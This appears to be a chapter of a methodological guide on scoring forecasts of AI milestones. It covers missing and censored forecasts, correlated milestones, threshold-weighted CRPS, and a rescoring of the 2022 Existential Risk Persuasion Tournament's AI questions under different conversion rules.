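An average over the whole life of a question is unfair to people who answered early. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes comparing each forecast instead with the median of the preceding eleven forecasts by different people. Those people had roughly the same news as the forecaster, though the eleven forecasts may go back a long way when few people are forecasting.

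Where question averages are doubtful, the analyst can compare two people on just the questions both answered. In the table, Ruth beats Sam on A and D by an average of 0.055, and beats Tess on B and D by 0.050. Tess beats Sam on C and D by 0.005. This works because the p(1 − p) part of an expected Brier score depends only on the question, so it cancels when both people answer the same one. It assumes that the shared questions are a fair sample of each person's ability. With little overlap, the results can form a circle in which Ruth beats Sam, Sam beats Tess and Tess beats Ruth. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, combine head-to-head results between AI forecasting systems with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single strength rating so that the ratings together best fit all the results.

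A third approach is to fill in the missing scores. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide for the forecast-scoring package scoringutils, lists several choices, including the average score on the question, the worst score and the score of a baseline. The last row below uses a baseline that always says 50%.

| Missing score replaced by | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question average | 0.133 | 0.173 | 0.168 |
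| Worst score on the question | 0.135 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| 0.25, the score for saying 50% | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.168 |

Filling in 0.25 for missing scores puts Sam first again. It hurts Ruth because she skipped an easy question, and helps Sam because he skipped B, on which the others averaged 0.30. Filling in the question average treats people as if they would have done about as well as everyone else, so a weak forecaster gains by skipping questions. Filling in the worst score discourages skipping but also penalizes people who had a good reason for not answering.

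The same choice arises for missing days. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that the organisers of a geopolitical forecasting tournament gave latecomers the median score for each day before their first forecast. Under this rule, someone who makes no forecast during the uncertain early months still gets the median score for them.

The reason a forecast is missing matters more than the formula used to adjust for it. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the organisers assigned each respondent a random set of tasks, so missing answers are unrelated to skill and averages by question are fair. But people quoted in the press choose their own subjects, and a researcher may stay silent about exactly the milestones she understands least. Correcting for that by filling in scores requires guessing what she would have said.

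### Difficulty adjustments in ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the test of AI models and people described earlier, depends on such an adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters and the AI systems answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it is right about the design. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the adjusted score for a question is

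adjusted Brier = Brier − question difficulty + average difficulty.

For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score.

The adjustment seems to help. Dominus reports a simulation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the true ranking of forecasters was known. Rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score. But when the market's score on a question is worse by 0.10, the average forecaster's is worse by only about 0.067, so subtracting the market's full score favors people who answered questions on which the market did badly. Dominus calculates that this made almost no difference to the superforecasters' result, because their mix of questions happened to balance out.

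The last term in the formula changes whenever new questions enter the pool, so two index values are comparable only if they come from the same day. The superforecasters' published index, for example, fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and their difficulty relative to the market stayed the same.

The index is 100 × (1 − √average adjusted Brier). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* first claimed that this was strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores, but withdrew the claim in March 2026. With one unadjusted question, the square root of the Brier score is the distance between the probability and the outcome, so the index becomes the linear score, which is improper because it gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. Averaging the scores from many questions before taking the root makes that incentive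 much weaker.

### Twenty milestones, two tests

Even when everyone answers the same questions, a long list of milestones can provide very little evidence about who forecasts well, because a single development can decide many of them. For example, a better method of training AI models might raise scores in coding, mathematics and computer use within months. A group that expected fast progress would then do better on all three milestones because it was right about that one development.

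Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit related questions by making one bet across all of them. Suppose 20 milestones each have a 50% chance, and a single advance will bring either all of them or none. A calibrated forecaster says 50% for each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 90% for each scores 0.01 if the advance comes and 0.81 if it doesn't. His expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but he has an even chance of beating the calibrated forecaster. If the milestones were independent, he would need at least 15 of the 20 to arrive to do so, which has a probability of about 2%.

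Allowing for this starts with the margin of error for independent questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions varies by luck with a standard deviation of less than δ/√N. For 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1, a gap above 0.02 (two standard deviations) is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

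If the questions are correlated, N should be replaced by the effective number of questions:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between milestones in the amount by which one group beats the other. For 20 milestones and groups whose forecasts typically differ by 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of milestones | Margin of error (two standard deviations) |
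|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

A lead of 0.15 would be convincing if the milestones were independent, but not if ρ were even 0.2. Adding more milestones of the same kind hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, a hundred milestones are worth fewer than two independent ones. Surveying more people doesn't help either, since everyone in the group is scored against the same outcomes.

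The correlation ρ depends on the groups as well as on the milestones. If one group is more optimistic about every milestone, a general advance in AI helps its scores on all of them, and ρ is high. But if one group expects more progress in robotics and the other expects more in mathematics, ρ may be low even though the milestones tend to arrive together.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ρ for AI forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified fell short of the median forecast while Cybench and OSWorld beat it, but the survey's five benchmark results from one year are too few to estimate a correlation.

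A practical alternative is to treat each cluster of related milestones as one observation. Before looking at the scores, the analyst puts milestones in the same cluster if the same advance would probably move them in the same period. Suppose 20 milestones form four clusters, in which one group's lead over the other is 0.12, 0.02, −0.04 and 0.10. The average lead is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.037. With four observations, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors each way, from −0.07 to 0.17, so either group could be better. If all the milestones belong in one cluster, the analyst cannot calculate a margin of error from the data and has to wait for another year's results or show how the conclusion changes under several values of ρ.

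## Scoring milestones that have not happened yet

When forecasts are scored, some milestones will not have happened yet. The analyst knows only that they will arrive later than today, if at all. Statisticians call this censoring. The CRPS formula needs an arrival date, which these milestones do not yet have. Scoring only the milestones that have arrived favours people who predicted early arrival, and waiting for the rest may mean never scoring the forecasts.

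### Counting only what has arrived

Suppose each of ten milestones has an even chance of taking two years or twelve, and nobody can tell which. Nora gives those odds for all ten, while Emil says every one will take two years. After five years, five milestones have arrived, all in year two. On those five, Emil has a perfect CRPS of 0. Nora's is 2.5 years, because her forecast gives a 50% probability of arrival by any date between year two and year twelve. When the other five arrive in year twelve, Emil's average over all ten becomes 5 years, while Nora's is still 2.5. Emil looked better at year five because only the milestones that arrived early, as he had predicted, had been scored.

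The same problem affects forecasts of things other than dates. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecasts with those of an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of them. Over all cases, the extremist had a much larger average error, 2.51 against 0.64. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller, 1.16 against 1.35. They compare this with how economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. They advise grouping cases by what forecasters said and never by the outcome.

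An analyst can make this mistake when listing milestones, before calculating any score. Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports cover events that occur and rarely mention when something unsurprisingly fails to happen. Someone who collects AI achievements from the news and then looks up who predicted them has therefore included only milestones that have happened.

Waiting for every milestone to happen before scoring the forecasts avoids the bias but delays the scoring indefinitely. The researchers surveyed in 2016 estimated that the automation of every occupation was more than a century away. Other milestones may never happen, and an analyst could never confirm that they won't.

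### The Brier score up to a cutoff

The solution is to score deadlines instead of arrivals. Once a deadline has passed, every milestone has an outcome for it, including those that still haven't happened. Levermore did this for a single deadline, 5.5 years after the 2016 survey. Taggart and colleagues do it for every deadline up to a fixed cutoff τ, which they measure from the day of the forecast:

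twCRPS = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

This is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over deadlines as the CRPS does but stops at τ. If the milestone hasn't arrived by τ, the target is 0 at every deadline up to τ, so the analyst doesn't need to know the arrival date t.

If no AI bestseller has appeared by the end of 2028, Ruth's forecast from the start of 2026 scores 0.05 years. A bestseller at the end of 2029 would raise her total to the 0.49 years calculated earlier, but the 0.05 years already scored would not change.

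A five-year cutoff puts Nora and Emil in the right order. Nora scores 0.75 years on every milestone. Emil scores 0 on the five that arrived and 3 on the five that didn't, for an average of 1.5 years.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper for the part of the curve it covers, and what a forecaster says about later dates doesn't affect the score. An analyst can therefore use it to score people who give some probability to "never". They can also score a forecast from a website that shows dates only up to 2036, if the cutoff is 2036 or earlier.

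Another option is the censored logarithmic score, which equals the usual logarithmic score if the milestone arrives before the cutoff τ. If it doesn't, the score is −ln(1 − F(τ)), where F(τ) is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by τ.

An older method, the survival-CRPS, looks almost the same but is not proper. It gives the full CRPS to milestones that arrived before the cutoff, but scores the others only up to the cutoff. If a forecaster gives some probability to dates well after the cutoff, that probability worsens her score at those later deadlines when the milestone arrives early, but can't improve it when the milestone is still missing at the cutoff, because those deadlines are then not scored. She therefore gets the best expected score by claiming that any milestone still missing at the cutoff will arrive immediately afterwards.

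### Five forecasters and 10,000 products

Taggart and colleagues tested these methods on the simulated products described earlier, whose three delays averaged three, two and one months. Two of the five forecasters have already appeared: Hannah, who knew the first two delays and used the correct distribution for the third, and Penny, who knew the same but predicted failure too early. The other three were:

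- Lucy knew only how long products last in general.
- Muli knew the length of the first delay for each product.
- Omar knew the same as Hannah but assumed that the third delay was three times as long on average, so his forecasts were too late.

Any sound score should put Hannah first, and Muli ahead of Lucy. These are their average scores in months, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Only failures by month 4 | All products, cutoff at month 6 | All products, cutoff at month 12 |
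|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Muli | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Hannah | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

About 21% of the products had failed by month 4. Scoring only those put Penny first, because products that fail early tend to have short third delays, and she always expected a short one. The survival-CRPS with a two-month cutoff also wrongly put Penny first, with 0.005 to Hannah's 0.007. The threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored logarithmic score put Hannah first at both cutoffs.

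Omar had the better average Brier score at six months (0.380 to Muli's 0.440), and Muli had the better one at twelve (0.920 to Omar's 0.943). Both results are valid. Omar knew more about each product, which helped him most at early deadlines, but his habit of predicting late failure hurt his score more at later ones. Plotting the average score at each deadline shows that Omar did better up to about 6.5 months and Muli from about 7.

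Under a proper score, only a forecaster who uses the best available information correctly is guaranteed to rank first on average, and the order of the others may not be stable. Like Muli and Omar, real forecasters of AI all fall short of that standard, so an analyst should expect some rankings to depend on the cutoff and should publish the scores at each deadline along with the total.

### Why medians can be scored and means cannot

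Many AI forecasts give a single date. Taggart and colleagues prove that an analyst can score such a forecast fairly at a cutoff date, even if the milestone has not happened by then, when the forecast is a median or another percentile, but not when it is a mean.

If a forecaster's median falls before the cutoff, her curve has already reached 50%, and nothing she believes about later dates can move it. If it falls after the cutoff, the analyst can record it as "later than the cutoff" and lose only the detail that nobody can check yet. For a median x and an arrival date t, the score is the absolute error after moving any later date back to the cutoff:

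|min(x, τ) − min(t, τ)|

If a milestone has not happened by a five-year cutoff, a median forecast of three years has an error of two years, and a median of eight years has an error of zero. Other percentiles are scored the same way, but with quantile loss instead of absolute error.

A mean depends on how late the late dates are. Suppose two researchers each give a milestone a 90% chance of arriving in exactly two years. One puts the remaining 10% on year 12 and the other puts it on year 40. Their medians are both two years, but their means are

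0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.0 years

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 years.

Suppose two researchers forecast when a milestone will arrive, and their mean forecasts are 3.0 and 5.8 years. Both give the same odds that it arrives in year two, and both expect that otherwise it won't arrive by year ten. An analyst who scores them at year ten will see one of those two outcomes, so under any scoring formula the same date has the best expected score for both researchers. That date can't match both means, so at least one researcher would gain by misreporting hers.

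Scoring medians is fair, but the score can't separate two people whose dates both lie beyond the cutoff. In the simulation, Lucy's and Muli's 90th percentiles both fell after month 6 for about 97% of products. At that cutoff, 10,000 cases were too few to tell them apart, but a run of 500,000 showed that Muli was better.

### Two forecasters and two scoring dates

Suppose Nora and Emil now forecast five AI milestones: winning a poetry prize, designing a bridge, running a restaurant kitchen, refereeing a football match and teaching a school class. Neither can tell which will come first, so each gives one curve for all five. AI wins a poetry prize in the first year and designs a bridge in the second. By the end of year six, it hasn't done any of the other three.

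| Years after the forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Nora | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share that had arrived | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

With one deadline a year, the threshold-weighted CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores at the deadlines that have passed. Each row of the table shows the average CRPS over the milestones in that row.

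| Milestones counted | Scoring date | Emil | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived only | Year 3 | 0.86 | 1.90 |
| All five | Year 3 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Arrived only | Year 6 | 0.96 | 3.00 |
| All five | Year 6 | 1.98 | 1.53 |

Emil wins on both dates if only the milestones that have arrived are scored, and his lead grows even though his forecasts are getting worse. If all five milestones are scored, Emil wins at year three and Nora wins at year six. At each deadline, the forecaster whose probability was closer to the share of milestones that had arrived has the better average Brier score. Emil's probability matched that share exactly for year two, but for year five it was 45 percentage points too high, while Nora's matched exactly.

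The medians are less informative. Emil's is year three and Nora's is year six. At the first scoring date both are counted as "year three", so the forecasters tie. At the second date Emil's average error is 2.4 years and Nora's is 1.8.

After three years, an analyst could say that Emil's probabilities had been more accurate for deadlines of up to three years on these five milestones. Later events can't make that statement false. The analyst would have been wrong to add that Emil was right about when AI would do all five things, because the score did not cover years four to six.

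The analyst could also have calculated how much the year-six result could still change. If no more milestones arrived, Nora would lead by 0.44 at year six. If the other three all arrived in year four, Emil would lead by 1.12. Publishing that range with the first verdict shows readers how much of the disagreement is unresolved. In either case, five milestones would be weak evidence about forecasting skill.

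### Questions that close early

Forecasting platforms face a related problem. The question "Will an AI write a bestseller before 2029?" closes as soon as an AI writes one, but otherwise stays open until the end of 2028. The average Brier score described earlier divides by the time the question was open. That time is shorter when the answer is yes, so forecasts made before an early yes get too much weight.

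*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* works through an extreme case. A question has a 10% chance of resolving as yes after two weeks. If it doesn't, it will resolve as no after a year. The forecaster gives a probability p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the answer is yes, those two weeks are the whole life of the question. If it is no, they are only 2/52 of it. Her expected score is

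0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest when p is 74%. Reporting 74% gives her an expected score of 0.026, while her honest 10% gives 0.081. Hoga and Lehmann's impatient forecasters exaggerated because they cared more about early scores, but this rule rewards exaggeration even in someone who is perfectly patient.

The remedy is to divide by the question's planned length, 52 weeks, even if it resolves early. Both terms then carry the factor 2/52, and the best report is 10% again. When Sempere and Lawsen wrote in 2021, Metaculus already used planned length, while Good Judgment Open and other sites on the same software did not. Dividing by planned length makes questions that resolve early count for less, which surprised new Metaculus users so often that the site added an explanation to its help page. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It said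 it had raised the problem during a US government forecasting tournament, where the other participants voted to keep the existing rule.

It is hard to know how much the flaw changed people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the early probabilities look too high, but they doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately. Still, a forecaster who always overestimates the chance of early arrival benefits without trying to. Anyone using old platform scores for AI questions should recalculate them from the forecast histories, using each question's planned length.

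### Forecasts issued in different years

The theory of Taggart and colleagues assumes that every forecast has the same cutoff, measured from the day it was issued. Collections of AI forecasts rarely meet this assumption. On 1 January 2027, a forecast from the start of 2017 has ten years of follow-up, one from the start of 2022 has five and one from the start of 2025 has two.

Suppose an analyst at the start of 2027 wants to score 100 five-year forecasts, 50 made at the start of 2022 and 50 at the start of 2025. Every milestone has a 20% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five, and the results match those odds exactly. In the older group, 25 milestones have arrived and 25 haven't. In the newer group, ten have arrived and the other 40 have three years left. If the analyst drops those 40, 35 of the remaining 60 milestones have arrived, or 58%. Someone who forecast 58%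 for every milestone would then score better than someone who correctly forecast 50%.

*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) proposes scoring each horizon only on the cases that began at least that long ago. Here the analyst must leave out the whole newer group, including the ten milestones that have already happened. Even correct predictions are left out, because the late milestones that would balance them are not yet in the data. Similarly, if a forecast says a milestone will happen by 2030 and it happens in 2026, the analyst should still keep the forecast out of the average until 2030, when forecasts with the same deadline can also be counted as failures.

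They tested the rule on customers of the music service KKBox, who had subscribed on different dates and whose records all ended on 29 January 2017. They compared two models that predicted when customers would leave. One was trained without the undecided customers, so it was biased towards predicting early departures. At long horizons, this model scored better than the other under the most common censoring correction. It scored worse under their rule.

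The rule can be applied to AI forecasts in two practical ways. The first is to compare forecasts over one horizon, such as five years, using only those that are at least that old. This is easy to explain, but it discards recent forecasts, and a ten-year horizon may leave almost none. The second is to group forecasts by year of issue. Each group has its own common cutoff, so the analyst can calculate the threshold-weighted CRPS within it and compare people only with others in the same group. Before combining the groups, the analyst should divide each lead by the length of the group's cutoff. Otherwise the oldest group will dominate because its scores have been adding up for longest.

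Grouping also prevents an unfair comparison of totals. A forecaster from 2017 has accumulated ten years of penalties and one from 2025 only two, so the 2025 forecaster will usually have the lower total even if both are equally good.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring can remain proper when follow-up times differ or are random. In medical studies, researchers may not know how long they would have followed a patient who died early, so the method averages over the possible follow-up times. An analyst of dated AI forecasts knows how long each has been running and can stop each score at that point without this averaging. The paper also warns against scores that use the forecast itself to make up for missing outcomes, because in its experiments they sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution.

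Their result requires that the length of follow-up is uninformative about the arrival date beyond what the analyst has already accounted for. AI forecasts can break this condition. People in 2025 may have chosen milestones that were closer to being reached than those chosen in 2017, so shorter follow-up would coincide with earlier arrival. Comparing people only on the same milestones, using forecasts issued in the same year, avoids this problem. That comparison doesn't help if the analyst picks the scoring date because a milestone has just arrived, which favors everyone who predicted it early. The safest protection is to announce the scoring dates when collecting the forecasts.

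## How conversion choices change which group looks more accurate

Suppose the head of an AI laboratory says "five years" about each of four milestones. In the same week, the median respondent to a survey gives each milestone a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within eight. Six years later, two of the four have arrived. To compare the two forecasts' accuracy, an analyst needs each side's probability of arrival within six years, but neither gave one.

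If the head meant that he was 90% sure of arrival within five years, the analyst can carry the 90% forward to year six. His average Brier score is then

(2 × (1 − 0.9)² + 2 × 0.9²) / 4 = 0.41.

If five years was his median and the yearly hazard is constant, his probability at six years is 1 − 2^(−6/5), or 56%, and he scores 0.254.

The survey answers, 10% at three years and 50% at eight, can also be converted in more than one way. Using the last percentile passed by six years gives a probability of 10%, which scores 0.41. Fitting a lognormal curve through both answers, with a log-spread of ln(8/3) / 1.28 = 0.77, gives 35% at six years, which scores 0.271.

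| "Five years" read as | Survey read by | Head | Survey | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% deadline | Rounding down | 0.41 | 0.41 | Tie |
| 90% deadline | Lognormal | 0.41 | 0.271 | Survey |
| Median | Rounding down | 0.254 | 0.41 | Head |
| Median | Lognormal | 0.254 | 0.271 | Head, narrowly |

The forecasts and outcomes are the same in every row. When someone gives the same probability p to every milestone and a share k of them arrive, the average Brier score is

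(p − k)² + k(1 − k).

Here k is 0.5, so a forecast's score depends only on its distance from 50%, and 90% scores the same as 10%. By the same formula, someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, better than both sides in every row.

The choice of conversion rule matters here because the outcome fell between the two forecasts. The survey would have been more accurate in all four pairings if only one milestone had arrived, and the head would have been more accurate in all four if three had. An analyst can quickly check whether a ranking might depend on the conversion rule by seeing whether the share of milestones that arrived lies between the two sides' probabilities.

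### The 2022 tournament

In some comparisons everyone answers the same questionnaire, so there are no quotes to interpret. The largest one that includes AI milestones is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the tournament's 169 participants. Some of the experts specialized in AI and others in fields such as nuclear weapons or biology. Participants worked through four stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

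By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarizes the accuracy report that followed in 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the differences weren't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

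On AI alone, the two groups look very different. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
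| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

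In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Someone writing about the tournament could use the AI questions to report that experts beat superforecasters, or these two climate questions to report the opposite.

The participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of human extinction and other long-term dangers, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

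### How a percentile becomes 2.3%

The Olympiad question asked for a year, so someone had to convert participants' dates into the 2.3% and 8.6% probabilities. On the tournament's other date question about AI, Hadshar reports 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the Olympiad answers had the same form and 2.3% was a typical superforecaster's probability, then that person's 5th percentile was later than July 2025. The stated percentiles would show only that the probability was between 0% and 5%, and the exact figure of 2.3% would depend on the curve fitted to those percentiles.

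Take a participant whose 5th percentile is four years away and whose median is twelve. AI systems reached gold after 2.7 years.

| Conversion rule | Probability at 2.7 years | Brier | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round down | 0% | 1.00 | infinite |
| Lognormal | 1.3% | 0.97 | 4.3 |
| Straight line from zero | 3.4% | 0.93 | 3.4 |

The Brier score hardly changes, but the logarithmic score depends almost entirely on a part of the curve that the participant never described.

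The analyst must also decide how to combine the group's forecasts. If one superforecaster in ten had said 20% and the others about 0.3%, the average would be 2.3% and the median 0.3%. Some answers may not describe a possible curve. Ma (2024), in a conference poster on forecasting formats, gives examples of incoherent answers to percentile questions. An analyst can put such answers in order or drop them, and either choice may change the group's probability.

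Another choice is how to treat forecasters who left some percentiles blank. Dropping them shrinks groups that may already be small, while keeping them means that a group's median curve can be based on different people at different percentiles. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters, depending on the percentile, answered the question about the date of advanced AI, but only nine AI experts did. Five AI experts answered the question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists.

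An analyst would need to take even more care when filling in blanks. Suppose the superforecasters had skipped 37% of their answers to the four AI questions, the experts had skipped none, and the analyst had entered 50% for each blank. The superforecasters' average would have risen from 9.7% to 24.6%, the same as the experts', because of the values entered for the skipped answers.

The institute's summary doesn't include the curve used to produce the percentages or explain how blanks were treated. Readers can rescore the published percentages, but they can't check how much those percentages depend on the conversion.

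### What the average probability measures

The averages of 9.7% and 24.6% are linear scores, which reward exaggeration. Applying proper scores to the published percentages keeps the experts ahead:

| Average over the four AI outcomes | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (higher is better) | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 2.60 | 1.55 |

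These scores treat each group as a single forecaster, so they don't show how its members did individually.

A proper scoring formula doesn't make the comparison fair, because all four events in the earlier table happened. Suppose the tournament had also included four AI milestones that didn't arrive, and both groups had given them the same probabilities as the first four. The groups would tie at 50% on the linear score, because the experts would lose as much on the second set as they gained on the first. The experts would still lead on the Brier score, with 0.33 against the superforecasters' 0.42 (lower is better). If four milestones didn't arrive for every one that did, the superforecasters would lead on both scores.

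The three benchmark rows also appear to reward excessive optimism. A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability of any exact value is close to zero, and the percentages presumably refer to the score that AI reached or anything higher. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this probability averages 50% over many questions, because the actual score is equally likely to fall at any percentile of her distribution. A forecaster can exceed 50% only by luck or by being too optimistic. Someone certain that AI would get every question right on every benchmark would have received 100%.

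The same is true of the Olympiad row. A participant who was certain that AI would win gold in 2023 would score 100%, despite being wrong by about two years. The Brier and logarithmic scores have the same flaw when the analyst sets the threshold at the level AI reached or the deadline at the day it succeeded. An analyst should use a threshold set in 2022, or score the whole distribution with the CRPS.

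Neither group comes close to 50%, so both underestimated AI. The superforecasters were further off, and that part of the finding doesn't depend on rewarding optimism. But a high score on a surprising result isn't proof of skill. In Ma's simulations, when a result was far from what anyone should have expected, only poor forecasters who gave extreme probabilities could get a perfect score.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same ranking in a later period. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. This makes it less likely that the result on the four tournament questions was a fluke, although progress was fast in both periods. Forecasts from a period of slow progress would test whether the experts know more about AI or just tend to predict faster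 progress.

### Crowds and simple baselines

In the tournament, taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. That is more than five times the 0.18 gap between the best and worst groups. An analyst could therefore make either group look much more accurate by comparing its median forecast with the other group's individual forecasts.

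The well-known claim that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by 30% partly rests on a mismatch of this kind. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* disputes the claim. The Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts did beat the analysts, but part of that lead came from the project's weighting algorithm, which does better than a prediction market. The review also found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with generalists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

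The tournament's individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple baselines, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The combined forecasts didn't beat the trend baseline either. They did slightly better than the no-change baseline, though the evidence for this is weak. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that move slowly, which favors both baselines.

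"No change" would have been a very poor forecast for the four AI outcomes. It assigns Olympiad gold a probability of zero, so its Brier score on that question is 1 and its logarithmic score is infinite. A baseline with the best score across 38 questions can therefore have the worst score on the AI questions, so the analyst should publish its score for each subject.

### Rescoring the Olympiad forecasts

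The Olympiad is the clearest AI milestone in the tournament because it has a date. If we take 2.3% and 8.6% as the probabilities of gold by July 2025, the experts win under every formula, but the size of their lead varies:

| Score | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 times as high |
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 | 12% lower |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 | 35% lower |

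The Brier score makes the two groups look similarly wrong because both gave probabilities far from 100%. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio of the probabilities, so it treats the difference between 2.3% and 8.6% as large. The Brier score is more useful for judging whether either group expected gold, while the logarithmic score is better for judging whose forecast was stronger evidence that gold was possible.

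The error in years is the distance from each group's median date to July 2025. Since the question asked for a year, an analyst with the individual answers should use the stated medians. Someone who had only the two percentages would have to work back to a median, and the result would depend on the shape of the curve:

| Assumed shape | Superforecasters' error | Experts' error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
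| Lognormal, log-spread 0.5 | 4.6 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| Lognormal, log-spread 1 | 17 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| Constant yearly hazard | 78 years | 18 years | 60 years |

For example, with a constant hazard, a 2.3% chance within 2.7 years implies a median of

2.7 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.023) = 80 years.

The last row is hard to believe, because few people who gave gold an 8.6% chance within three years would have expected to wait two decades for it. But it shows how much a needless conversion can distort a forecast. The groups stay in the same order in all three rows, because when both curves have the same shape and spread, the group with the lower early probability always gets the later date.

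The order could still reverse if the groups had different spreads. A group with a log-spread of 0.5 and a 2.3% early probability has a median of 7.3 years, while one with a log-spread of 1 and an 8.6% early probability has a median of 10.6 years. The first group would have a smaller error in years but a worse Brier score. An analyst should therefore calculate the error in years separately, from the stated medians, before claiming that the experts were also more accurate on dates.

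### Fixing one rule in advance

An analyst who chooses a conversion rule after seeing the outcomes can, even without meaning to, choose one that favours a preferred group. The usual protection is to publish the rule before scoring. In the four-milestone example, the analyst might commit to treating a date without a probability as a median, assuming a constant hazard and fitting a lognormal curve to survey answers. Under those rules, the head wins by 0.254 to 0.271.

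But a rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. If the head meant a 90% deadline, the published plan gives him a score of 0.254 that he didn't earn. Unforeseen cases can also come up. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a 2018 study of long-range forecasts by Mullins, who had registered the study beforehand but still had to take forecasts from a slightly different set of documents than planned. A small departure does little harm if the analyst reports it.

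The outcomes of old predictions are often already known when the quotes are coded. In that case, the analyst can withhold the speakers' names and the results, and have two people code each quote separately. The coders may still recognise famous predictions and guess who made them, but their disagreements show which quotes are ambiguous.

Todd's article shows the danger of choosing a conversion rule after the outcomes are known. He found that leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. This conversion rule may be good, but he drew it from the same 18 months that it describes, so it needs to be tested on the next 18. It also may not carry over to longer forecasts. If we stretch "five years" in the same proportion, to between five and 15 years, and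 spread the probability evenly, the laboratory head's forecast gives a 10% chance by six years and scores 0.41.

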